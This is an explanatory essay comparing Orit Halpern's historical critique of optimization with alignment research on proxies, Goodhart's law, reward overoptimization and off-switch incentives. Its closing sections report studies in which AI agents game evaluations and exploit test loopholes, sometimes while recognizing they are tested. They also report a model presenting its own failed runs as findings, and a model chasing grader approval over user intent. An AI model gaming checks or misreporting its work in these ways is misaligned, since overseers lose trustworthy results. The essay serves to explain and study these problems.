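# Orit Halpern's critique of optimization and what it means for AI objectives

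## Orit Halpern's work and the terms of the comparison

Orit Halpern is an American historian of science and media theorist who holds the chair of Digital Cultures at Technische Universität Dresden. She and her co-authors study optimization, which means finding the best or a good-enough solution for a given goal under given constraints. They treat it as a way of knowing the world that took its present shape after the Second World War, under conditions that historians can describe and date, whereas engineers usually treat it as a neutral technique. Optimization also worries researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend or ought to want. They have the more practical concern that a system that gets very good at raising a number may do so in ways nobody wanted.

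### Smartness and the IBM speech

Halpern earned her doctorate at Harvard in 2006 with a dissertation on cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication in animals and machines. Her first book, *Beautiful Data* (2014), is a history of big data and interactive media since 1945. In it, she argues that attention, observation and truth have histories, and that what people accept as a clear view or a fact depends on where and when they live.

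Halpern developed the idea of smartness with Robert Mitchell, a literary scholar, and Bernard Dionysius Geoghegan, a historian of media. *The Smartness Mandate* (Halpern, Mitchell and Geoghegan, 2017), an article in the journal *Grey Room*, outlined the argument. Halpern and Mitchell then wrote a book with the same main title (2023). MIT Press released it in January 2023 with a 2022 copyright date, so citations give either year.

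The article begins with a speech that Sam Palmisano, then the chair of IBM, gave on November 6, 2008 to the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank whose members include senior figures from government, finance, law and the media. The American subprime mortgage market had just collapsed and set off a worldwide economic crisis, but Palmisano instead described "A Smarter Planet", the title of his speech, in which fast networks and connected objects would supply the data to organize production, improve marketing and even support democracy.

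Halpern and colleagues grant that little of this was new in 2008. They are interested in the accompanying promise that automated and apparently apolitical decisions would carry the human species through its environmental and economic crises. Palmisano's answer to the crash was to spread intelligence among objects and networks and let the whole system adjust itself as shocks arrived, where someone else might have chosen planning and regulation.

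The authors use the term "smartness" for this way of knowing and acting, which uses sensors, large populations of data and learning algorithms. The smartness mandate is the political demand to extend smartness to every area of life. Their account has four elements. Smartness needs zones, which are spaces partly outside national law, modeled on the free-trade zone. Its agents, or something close to agents, are populations, a term the authors use more for large collections of varied data, such as film preferences or journeys across a city, than for groups of people. Its key operation is optimization, and its aim is resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and keep functioning.

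### An epistemology with a history

An epistemology is a way of knowing, including what counts as knowledge and how people obtain it. Halpern uses the word for both smartness and AI. The description of her TU Dresden project, *Speculative History of AI*, treats AI "not as a technology but as an epistemology", a frame that shapes what people build and how they picture the world. This is better read as a change of question than as a denial that the machines matter. Halpern wants to ask what kinds of humans and machines people want in the future, who wants them, and for whose benefit, rather than whether technology will replace humans.

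Developers built Songdo, a South Korean city, from scratch around a dense network of traffic, environmental and camera sensors. Engineers at the site told interviewers that the city was an "experiment", that the system did not work, and that the next version, somewhere else in the world, could fix the problems. Someone who treats Songdo as a technology asks whether the sensors work, while someone who treats it as an epistemology asks how a city that does not work can still count as a success. Halpern and colleagues answer that planners see every smart city as a demo of a later one, so nobody judges a finished product. The engineers' remarks come from a single site, so they illustrate this outlook well but don't show how common it is among planners.

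The authors call their history of smartness a genealogy and name the French philosopher Michel Foucault among their inspirations. This kind of history shows how a present practice arose from events that could have gone otherwise. In theirs, techniques from ecology, evolutionary biology, computer science and economics come together late in the twentieth century and displace an older ideal, which the historian Paul Erickson and his colleagues call Cold War rationality. Cold War strategists also preferred rules and calculation to personal judgment, but they expected a central authority to stay in charge, an expectation that advocates of smartness gave up.

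A good genealogist can show that a practice had a beginning, that people once managed without it, and that they brought assumptions into it from another field. That is enough to answer anyone who calls the practice natural or inevitable, but not to prove the practice mistaken. An algorithm with an embarrassing history may still find the shortest route, and the history of a goal does not settle whether the goal is good. A genealogist also cannot say what machines people would have built if events had gone differently, or whether those machines would have worked as well.

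### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

One everyday example illustrates most of the vocabulary that alignment researchers use. The manager of a call center wants her staff to solve customers' problems. Solved problems are hard to count, so she counts how many calls each clerk closes in an hour. At first the number is a fair guide, because clerks who know the products tend to finish sooner. Once she ties bonuses to it, clerks begin to hurry people off the line and avoid difficult cases. The number rises, but more and more customers have to call back.

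The count of closed calls is the objective here, meaning the quantity that people build or train a system to increase or reduce. It is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the manager really wanted. An objective need not be a proxy. If two people write chess programs to see which program wins, winning is both the objective and what they want. Most aims outside games have no built-in score, so somebody has to choose one.

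Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. This can happen in the call center without anyone being dishonest. The clerks may believe they are doing their job, because the manager has told them that their job is to close calls.

Developers of AI systems are in the manager's position. They cannot train a system directly on their wish for a helpful assistant. They need a number (in one common kind of training, a reward), and training then changes the system in whatever way raises that number. The field of AI alignment starts from the gap between the number and the wish behind it. Much of the field's work on current systems aims to get them to do the tasks that users set, helpfully and without side effects. Some researchers aim for systems that act on human values, or on the values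 people would hold after more reflection. Some in the field also fear that a very capable system with the wrong goals could cause human extinction, which is what they usually mean by existential risk.

### What Halpern has said about AI

Halpern's recent public statements on AI are mostly about its origins and the politics that came with it. In *AI, Neo-Liberal Economics and Reactionary Politics*, a talk that Dartmouth College filmed in May, Halpern (2025) discussed how neuroscience and AI converged with neoliberal economic thought, which trusts markets over state planning. In *Orit Halpern on Agentic Imaginaries* (2025), a June podcast interview, the New Models hosts summarized her position as being that these technologies are "neither inevitable nor inhuman". By their account, neoliberal theory, psychology and computer science came together in a particular way that created the incentives,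 political will and public desire for AI in its current form.

Her essays supply the history behind these claims, which centers on three men. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no single mind could hold the scattered knowledge an economy depends on, and that markets coordinate it instead. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that brains store patterns of connection between neurons rather than copies of what a person has seen. In the 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network. A neural network is a program of many simple connected units that learns as the strengths of its connections, or weights, change. In *The Future will not be Calculated* (2022), Halpern finds the same idea in all three men's work, that minds, machines and economies can adapt without anyone governing them.

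In *Financializing Intelligence*, Halpern (2023) extends this history to finance. The Black-Scholes model of 1973 let traders price an option, the right to buy a stock later at a fixed price, from how much the stock's price fluctuates, without needing a view on what the company was worth. Halpern sees this as another case of the same idea, that people can act successfully without a true picture of the whole. She concludes that if nobody can see the whole of society, nobody can point to a structural injustice and plan a remedy, and opponents of a measure such as affirmative action can describe it as interference with a system that learns best when left alone. She reworked the essay as a book chapter, *Models, Markets, and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where she named this development the "financialization of cognition".

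Rosenblatt's debt to Hebb and Hayek is on record. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Bruder and Halpern (2021) quote his statement that the perceptron concept "has been heavily influenced by Hebb and Hayek". The evidence that Hayek drew on Hebb is weaker. Halpern writes in both versions of the finance essay that Hayek's idea came directly from Hebb. Yet in the preface that Bruder and Halpern quote, Hayek says only that Hebb's theory is similar in many respects to his own and that he hopes the two books will complement each other. This reads more like recognizing a colleague with similar ideas than acknowledging a source.

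Halpern quotes at length a passage from Hayek that also bears on objectives, although she does not use it that way. Hayek wrote that the economic problem is to make the best use of resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". If he was right, no planner could write down society's objective. Some alignment researchers raise a similar difficulty when they doubt that anyone can state human values as a training score.

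Her newest article on the subject, *The Ideology of the Neural Network*, appeared in *Human Computation* in March 2026. It covers the same decades and connects them to finance and the alt-right. Halpern also hopes that people who know this history can contest the current idea of intelligence and work toward a "more diverse and equitable AI".

### Whether she addresses alignment

Neither *Optimal Brain Damage* nor either version of the finance essay mentions AI alignment or Goodhart's law. Both versions of the finance essay also leave out existential risk and reward in the training sense. According to their published summaries, the Dartmouth talk, the podcast interview and the 2026 article are about other subjects. Halpern may well have discussed alignment in a lecture or seminar, but any link between her account of optimization and Goodhart's law is an inference, not a position she takes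 in these texts.

Halpern comes closest to existential risk in a project called Against Catastrophe. TU Dresden's *Current Research Projects* describes it in terms of surviving a catastrophic world more equitably and democratically, and looking beyond "apocalyptic thinking". The project covers design, architecture and technology in general.

Halpern's article with Johannes Bruder comes much nearer to the problem of proxies. It takes its title from a method that Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla of AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed in 1989. They deleted half or more of the weights in a trained network, and the smaller network worked as well or better. They chose weights whose removal would least affect the training error, the network's error on the examples it has learned from. Bruder and Halpern object that engineers who work like this put the "health" of the tool above its faithfulness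 to the world.

Stated this broadly, the objection goes too far. LeCun and his colleagues wanted small networks because they expected them to generalize better to unseen data, and Bruder and Halpern quote the passage where they say so. The article's other evidence is stronger. Researchers from Google and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, found that even when heavily pruned networks kept top scores on the usual benchmarks, pruning disproportionately harmed their performance on rare and under-represented cases. Bruder and Halpern say this could worsen existing bias in face recognition and medical diagnosis.

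An alignment researcher would probably call that result a proxy problem. The benchmark score stood in for good performance on everyone's data, and engineers could keep the score while losing some of that performance. Bruder and Halpern treat it as a question of fairness, and of who is left out when a network's makers decide what is redundant. The AI researchers they cite for support mostly study bias and discrimination. Among them are Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, whose 2021 paper with colleagues warned that language models can get too big. That choice of sources probably explains much of why the word "alignment" never comes up.

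## Halpern's account of optimization as a way of knowing

Pruning a neural network is one small case of optimization. Halpern gives a wider account in the 2017 article and, at greater length, in her book with Mitchell. She and her co-authors begin with the history of the word "optimization".

### A relative kind of best

On page 16 of the MIT Press edition of their book, Halpern and Mitchell write that the word "optimization" seems to have entered common English only in the 1950s. It came through electrical engineering, computer research and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Their evidence is Google Ngram, which counts words in scanned books, and a search of a large digital library of engineering papers. They found no uses of the word in the library's papers before 1904, some in the 1920s and a great many from the late 1940s on.

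Searches like these are better evidence of when a word came into use than of when a practice began. Mathematicians were using calculus to find the highest and lowest points of curves long before 1900, and a count of papers using the word also rises when engineers publish more papers. The authors present the searches only as notes toward a history that nobody has yet written.

They also distinguish optimization from the efficiency that Frederick Winslow Taylor and Frank Gilbreth pursued in factories around 1900, which concerned energy, fatigue and waste. An optimum, by contrast, exists only within a particular problem: "given these goals and these constraints, the optimal solution is X". A delivery firm that wants to drive the fewest miles gets one set of routes. If it wants the earliest arrivals instead, or forbids its drivers to work past six, it may get a different set, which is optimal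 for those goals and constraints.

The firm therefore can't learn from the calculation whether it was right to want the fewest miles. Halpern and Mitchell complain on page 27 that people now study how to move things from one place to another and neglect "whether they should be there at all". Most engineers would agree that their methods don't evaluate the goal, and many would call that an advantage because it leaves the choice to the client. Halpern and Mitchell object mainly to the belief that shopping, dating, school budgets and the fight against terrorism all can and should be optimized, but nothing in the definition of optimization supports the claim that they should be.

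### Fifty cities

Many practical problems have too many possible answers for anyone to check them all. On page 119 of the article, Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the engineer Dan Simon, in which a salesman must visit 50 cities and return home by the shortest route. From home he has 49 choices for his first stop, 48 for the next and so on, which gives 49!, or about 6.1 × 10^62, orderings. A trillion computers, each testing a trillion routes a second for 15 billion years, would test about 5 × 10^41, or roughly one route in every billion trillion. Halpern and colleagues conclude that optimization today means finding good-enough answers, which are probably close to the best but may not be the best.

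Yet Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson (1954), in *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem*, found the shortest road tour of 49 American cities, one in each of the 48 states of the time plus Washington, D.C., and proved that it was the shortest. They worked by hand at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and needed only a few weeks. They first left out seven East Coast cities and solved the problem for the other 42. The best tour ran directly from Washington to Boston, and the shortest road between them passes through all seven missing cities, so the same tour solved the full problem.

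They solved an easier problem instead of testing tours one by one. They gave each road a number, 1 if the tour uses it and 0 if not. The numbers on the roads at any city must add up to 2, because the salesman arrives once and leaves once. They then allowed fractions as well. Linear programming, a method for minimizing a total under simple limits, can solve this version quickly, and no real tour can be shorter than its answer, because every real tour also satisfies the limits. If the answer wasn't a tour (it might consist of separate loops), they added a limit that every real tour satisfies but this answer didn't, then solved again. Once the answer was a real tour, it had to be the shortest.

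Mathematicians call this the cutting-plane method and trace it to this case, according to the introduction to a reprint (Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson, 2010). Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, in *On the solution of traveling salesman problems*, list refinements that led to the solution of a case with 13,509 cities. In 2006 mathematicians solved one with 85,900.

So the figure of 49! rules out only brute force, which means testing every route. Halpern and colleagues word the sentence about the trillion computers carefully enough, but they are wrong to offer it as an example of problems that nobody can solve completely "even in principle". A weaker claim is still defensible, because Dantzig and colleagues promised only that their approach works "sometimes, at least", and nobody has since found a method that is sure to be quick for every set of cities. A courier whose traffic changes by the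 minute also can't wait for proof that a route is the best. Engineers do often settle for good-enough answers, but usually to save time and money, and they can use the easier problem to work out how far from the best those answers might be.

The point about goals still holds too. Dantzig and colleagues proved that their tour was the shortest by road, but this doesn't show that a salesman should care most about road distance.

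### Why engineers trust a good-enough answer

Where engineers have no such proof, they need another reason to trust an answer. One reason, which the article describes on page 120, is an algorithm's record on benchmarks, test problems whose best answer is already known. The authors' example is the Ackley function:

f(x, y) = −20 exp(−0.2 √(0.5(x² + y²))) − exp(0.5(cos 2πx + cos 2πy)) + e + 20

If f is the height of the ground at each point, the first term makes a wide funnel, and the cosines cover its sides with dimples about one unit apart. The lowest point is in the middle, at (0, 0), where the height is 0. A dimple, or local minimum, near (1, 0) has its floor at about 2.6. A program that only moves downhill will stop there, because the direct way to the middle first climbs above 3. An engineer can run several algorithms on this function, see how close each one gets to 0, and expect the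 best of them to do well on similar real-world problems.

The engineer has to judge how similar the real problem is. Nobody knows its lowest point in advance, so the engineer can't simply measure how far from that point the algorithm stopped.

Engineers also draw confidence from evolution. An evolutionary algorithm for the travelling salesman problem might start with a few hundred random tours, throw out the longest, splice together parts of the others and repeat for many generations. The computer scientist David Fogel described natural evolution as "a population-based optimization process". Halpern and colleagues answer in a footnote that accounts of evolution had often already borrowed from economics, game theory and computer science. If that's right, engineers who appeal to nature are partly appealing to their own field, though their algorithms are no worse at finding routes because of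 it.

### Failure, and improvement without an end

Someone who expects a search to get stuck can treat a poor result as information. Halpern and Mitchell describe British border software, studied by the political geographer Louise Amoore, that flags travelers partly by how late they bought a ticket, how they paid and what meal they chose. When the software flags someone wrongly, its designers can use the mistake to refine it. No system is ever fully optimized because its surroundings keep changing, and Halpern and Mitchell argue that this belief adds to the demand for more sensors and another round of optimization.

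Learning from mistakes is sensible, and a border agency that ignored its false alarms would be worse, but it becomes a problem when no result could count as a reason to stop. Songdo's engineers talked as if no result could when they moved their hopes to the next city. Halpern and her coauthors suggest that even the financial crash of 2008 could be treated as useful material for the next version. They don't show how often a failed project leads to a bigger one rather than being cancelled.

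The aim of this activity is resilience, an idea Halpern and colleagues trace to the ecologist C. S. Holling. In 1973 Holling distinguished resilience from stability, the ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance. A resilient system can change under severe pressure and still persist. Holling warned that managers who hold the harvest of a renewable resource at a steady maximum may alter the ecosystem so much that it collapses after a rare event it could once have absorbed. He was criticizing the optimization of yield. Halpern and colleagues argue that advocates of smartness turned his ecological idea into a general rule for living with uncertainty.

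On page 121, the article describes resilience as permanent management without ideals of progress or improvement. On page 125, it says that perpetual optimization needs "the premise that things can always be better". The two statements are compatible because "better" is relative here. An engineer can find each version faster or cheaper than the last without anyone having described the finished product. The article treats "Fix and Fortify", the slogan New York adopted after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, as an acceptance that more shocks will come. Planners could then keep improving a flood barrier without having to define a safe city.

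A slogan is weak evidence of a philosophy, and a coastal city is right to expect storms. The more serious worry is who benefits from resilience. Halpern and colleagues point out that a system can survive while some of the people in it don't, and that its managers may come to see certain groups as expendable.

### What the book adds

According to the article, smartness "aims most fundamentally at optimization". In the book, the same sentence ends with "derivation" instead, the authors' term for drawing value from uncertainty and failed optimization. The idea is modeled on the financial derivative, a contract whose value depends on something else. For example, a company that expects payment in a foreign currency can buy the right to exchange the money later at a rate agreed today. It still doesn't know what the rate will be, but it has limited how much it can lose from a bad one.

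Halpern and Mitchell explain on page 155 why smartness needs both optimization and derivation. Optimization requires a bounded problem with clear parameters, while derivation deals with what lies outside the boundary, where nobody can list the possibilities. They call the relation a dialectic, meaning that each drives the other. For example, a manager who optimizes a site still faces prices and accidents that she can't control. If she can hedge against them with bets that pay off when things go badly, she can afford to expand, which gives her more to measure and optimize.

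The authors apply the term "derivation" well beyond finance. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center built a large research collection from blood that its clinics had drawn for tests and would have thrown away, linking the samples to patients' records. Uber similarly made use of empty seats in private cars. In each case, the authors say, someone found value in what an earlier system had treated as waste or noise. The comparison is helpful, but it stretches the term. A currency option pays according to a contract and a published rate, and nothing like that ties the value of a medical study to a tube of leftover blood.

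### From Simon's ant to Black-Scholes

The book's history of derivation begins with a change in how economists and psychologists pictured decision-makers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in 1944, imagined someone who could measure the outcomes and calculate the best choice. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist working temporarily at RAND in 1955, doubted that real organizations behaved this way, since many couldn't agree on their goals. He proposed what came to be called bounded rationality, the idea that people choose sensibly within the limits of what they know and can compute. Simon later compared the decision-maker to an ant that deals with each obstacle as it meets it. The ant's path is complicated mostly because the ground it crosses is complicated.

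Halpern and Mitchell see the same idea in Simon's ant as in Hebb, Hayek and Rosenblatt, that useful behavior doesn't require a view of the whole. They then follow this idea to the economist Fischer Black, who argued in 1986 that markets depend on noise, a mass of small events that obscures what anything is really worth. Black wrote that "we are forced to act largely in the dark."

The authors are inconsistent about how closely Hebb and Simon are linked to the Black-Scholes equations. On page 146, they write that Simon's use of Hebb's theory provided the conceptual framework for the equations. In a note to the same page, they say they aren't claiming that Hebb or Simon directly influenced Black, Scholes or their colleague Robert Merton, only that a shared outlook made Black's view of markets easier to accept. The note's claim is safer. Black did hope to write his doctorate under Simon, but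 it didn't work out. The encyclopedia article *Black–Scholes model* traces the formula more directly to earlier work on markets by Louis Bachelier, Sheen Kassouf and Edward Thorp.

The formula is the book's main example of derivation, and a simple case shows how it works. A stock costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 tomorrow. An option to buy it tomorrow for $100 will then be worth $10 or nothing. A trader who buys half a share and sells one option ends up with $45 in both cases, either $55 minus the $10 she owes or $45 minus nothing. Ignoring interest, a certain $45 tomorrow should cost $45 today. Half a share costs $50, so the option must sell for $5. This price depends on how far the stock could move, not on how likely it is to rise. If the stock could move to $120 or $80 instead, the same reasoning would give $10.

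Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, extended this reasoning to prices that move continuously. For an option to buy a stock that pays no dividends, the price is

C = S₀ N(d₁) − K e^(−r(T − t)) N(d₂), with d₁ = [ln(S₀/K) + (r + σ²/2)(T − t)] / (σ√(T − t)) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√(T − t)

N(d) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve falls below d. The five inputs are the stock's current price (S₀), the price at which the option lets its owner buy (K), the interest rate on a safe investment (r), the time left (T − t) and the stock's volatility (σ), a measure of how widely its returns vary. The formula doesn't use the stock's expected return. Option formulas from the 1960s still included it, according to Macroption's *Black-Scholes Model History and Key Papers*.

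This supports Halpern and Mitchell's main point, that traders can agree on a price while disagreeing about the company. But they also say that a stock's volatility can be assessed only against the average movement of the whole market (pp. 127–128). In the standard formula, σ is the stock's own volatility. Black, whom they quote, describes starting from ten years of daily data on stock prices and dividends. He made some use of changes in the volatility of stocks generally, but only to help estimate σ. This weakens the claim that the option's value comes from comparing one stock's noise with that of other stocks.

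Halpern and Mitchell also misread the opening of the 1973 paper. Black and Scholes begin by saying that if options are correctly priced, nobody should be able to make sure profits from them. They reply that people do make money, so options can't be correctly priced. But a sure profit is one without risk, and traders can earn plenty by taking risks. Black and Scholes used the absence of sure profits to derive their formula, just as the $5 price was derived above. The formula also doesn't cut the option off from the company altogether, because the stock's current price already reflects whatever investors believe about the company.

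### The mine at Malartic

Halpern visited the Canadian Malartic gold mine in Quebec in August 2017, and the book uses the mine as an example of both optimization and derivation. The pit is about four kilometers wide. Software tracks each truck's movements, speed and load, and times its loading and maintenance so that work never stops. The geologist in charge of the site's reclamation told the visitors, "There is no more easy mining on earth." The company needs this precision because it digs roughly a ton of rock for every gram of gold.

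By the authors' figures, the mine will leave 700 million tons of waste rock by the end of its life. It will also leave ponds of tailings, the contaminated wastewater from processing the ore. This waste threatens the surrounding land with acid. Better software makes the problem worse in one respect, because it lets a company profit from poorer ore, which leaves more waste per gram of gold. Still, the same software could work under a limit on waste if the company or a regulator set one. The mine is good evidence that people can optimize movement and yield while causing harm that the calculation leaves out, but it is weaker evidence that optimization must work this way.

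The link to derivation is looser. Halpern and Mitchell say that futures and options markets manage the limits of the ore and the land, and they cite an estimate that bets on gold exceed ten times the yearly supply from new mining. But they report in a note that Agnico Eagle, the mine's owner, advertises that it does not sell gold futures, so most of the betting seems to happen after the gold has left the mine. Engineers at the site believed that more than 90 percent of the gold ends up in bank vaults, but Halpern and Mitchell couldn't confirm this.

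## How alignment researchers explain objectives that go wrong

The software at Malartic tracks trucks and gold but leaves the surrounding land out of its calculations. Alignment researchers have a general explanation for outcomes like this, though they usually apply it to AI systems. Halpern and Mitchell don't use that explanation for the mine, so applying it here is an inference.

In ordinary cases, a proxy is a fair guide to what people want, as the call center's count of closed calls was before the bonuses. But a system that searches hard for high scores will reach unusual cases, and it will favor those whose scores are higher than they should be. The gap between the score and what people wanted widens as the system searches harder.

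### The best of 100 options

Suppose an engineer has to choose one of 100 draft answers to a question. She can't see their true values, which follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She sees only each draft's score, which is its true value plus an independent error that follows the same distribution. If she picks the draft with the highest score, she can expect a score of about 3.55 but a true value of only about 1.77. If she could see the true values and picked the highest, she could expect about 2.51.

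The winning score is too high because she has selected partly for quality and partly for luck. The two vary equally here, so on average each supplies half of the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for other proportions. When value and error are independent, follow normal curves and average 0,

expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

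where Var, the variance, is the square of the standard deviation.

The engineer still does much better than by choosing at random, which would give her 0 on average. With 10,000 drafts, the winner's expected score rises to about 5.45 and its expected true value to about 2.72, so the gap between them grows from 1.77 to 2.72. Under these assumptions, searching more drafts widens the gap but never lowers the winner's expected true value.

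That changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are far more common than in a normal distribution. If the errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution, the top-scoring draft of 100 has an expected true value of about 0.06. With 1,000 drafts, it is about 0.006. A huge score almost always comes from a huge error, so the engineer would do about as well choosing at random.

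The result also changes if the system can influence the score. Suppose it has ten hours to spend on an answer. An hour of real work adds 1 point to both the answer's true value and its score, while an hour of flattering the grader adds 3 points to the score alone. The system scores highest by spending all ten hours on flattery, which adds nothing to the answer's true value. Adding graders may not help. In the first example, averaging ten scores with independent errors would raise the winner's expected true value from 1.77 to 2.39, but if all ten graders enjoy flattery, they make the same error and averaging doesn't remove it.

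Gao and colleagues take their names for these effects from a 2018 classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The example with normal errors is regressional Goodhart, and the flattery is adversarial Goodhart. In extremal Goodhart, a relation that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in unusual ones. Longer answers may be better among those that people have compared, but not when a system writes ten pages where a paragraph would do. In causal Goodhart, the score depends on something that accompanies quality without producing it. Well-informed writers may happen to write more, but padding a system's answers won't improve them.

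### When the objective leaves something out

An objective can be accurate about everything it covers and still lead to harm because it leaves things out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this problem and illustrates it with a website that recommends content. The website's designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement.

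Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16, and that no amount can fall below 0. As the system shifts attention toward revenue and engagement, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four amounts are 5. But the system can still raise its objective, so it continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

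In their general theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large. They assume that people always prefer more of every attribute, and that limited resources eventually force a system to lower one attribute to keep raising another. The system must maximize a fixed objective that omits at least one attribute. They also assume that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or bad state, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. Under these assumptions, neither a different algorithm nor a different choice of attributes for the objective would prevent the loss.

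This explanation depends mostly on two assumptions, scarcity and complete optimization. The mine at Malartic fits the first, because extracting more gold from poor ore leaves more waste on the land. Elsewhere, something good that the objective omits may improve along with it, as when an airline that reduces delays also ends up with calmer passengers. The second assumption is harder to meet, because companies run out of money or patience, and regulators step in, long before software reaches its highest possible score.

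Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes would help. The first is to have the system leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was. It then couldn't gain at people's expense, but someone would have to know what to protect. The second is to let people revise the objective as they go. Designers who stepped in when all four amounts reached 5 would have kept the full 20. This works reliably only if the system doesn't waste what it takes from the omitted attributes, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from intervening.

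### Experiments with language models

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization in language models in 2022. Developers commonly collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. They then tune the language model to score well on the reward model. Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) instead of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 comparisons labeled by the larger one, then optimized a language model to score well on the smaller ones.

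They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the program adjusts the language model itself toward higher scores. Both times, the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the large model's score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

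where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from the ones the language model would originally have given. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model, and the curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted what happened up to 60,000.

Normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in "true" scores, because with such errors, searching harder for high-scoring answers never lowers them. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since the small reward models had to score answers unlike those they were trained on. Larger reward models did better. Using a model to supply the "true" scores made the experiment precise, but it also meant the experiment left out the difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues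 also thought the language models of the time were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

Some newer models find ways around their tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports how often AI agents that use software tools exploited the evaluation. The rates range from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded on 88.5 percent of the tasks, so a model can do well without exploiting the evaluation.

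Those models date from 2025 or earlier. The experiments in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) include newer ones, which played series of text games with a loophole and could remember earlier games. Two of the five models never used the loophole. The other three, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often needed several games to find it, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Testing only the first game would have missed much of this. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), leading models also tend to obtain the answers to hard programming tasks instead of working them out, and some do so even after recognizing that they are being tested. The researchers chose these tasks for their difficulty, so models may cheat less on routine work.

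Benchmark scores can mislead without any cheating. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye of the research group Epoch AI had AI models do the group's regular work and graded the results against its standards for staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

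A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on their successors. The two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but on the hand-graded work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Neither met the employee standard. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's impression, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), was that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. That could explain why it matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the index but not on the hand-graded work, though the two may also just require different skills.

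### Remedies and their limits

Developers already use human feedback to learn objectives instead of writing them by hand. They usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), where r is each answer's reward. An answer with 1 point more than the other should win about 73 percent of the time. But people can only choose what looks better to them. In a 2017 experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

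Gao and colleagues calculate that developers could reduce overoptimization by repeatedly collecting new choices and retraining the reward model on them, though this wouldn't remove the loss from ordinary noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they trained language models directly on people's choices, without a reward model.

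Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences, but should be uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. This uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it calculates that an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner knows whether the action is good and stops it if not, the expected value is 6.

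A machine that is certain the action is good gains nothing by asking. The advantage of asking also depends on the owner's judgment. If she makes the wrong decision with probability p, asking is worth 6 − 10p, so acting at once is better when p is above 0.4. The machine also needs some account of human mistakes to learn from behavior. A person who loses at chess may play badly or may be letting a child win, and the moves alone might not show which.

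Another approach is to limit how hard a system optimizes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers on this, including one from 2016 in which Jessica Taylor suggested that a system could choose at random among high-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. In the example with Cauchy errors, choosing at random from the ten highest-scoring drafts gives an expected true value of more than 0.3, compared with 0.06 for the top draft. With normal errors, the same method lowers the expected value from 1.77 to about 1.22, and the engineer may not know which kind of error she has. Gao and colleagues tried a different limit, a penalty for moving far from the original language model, and found that it worked no better than stopping the training early.

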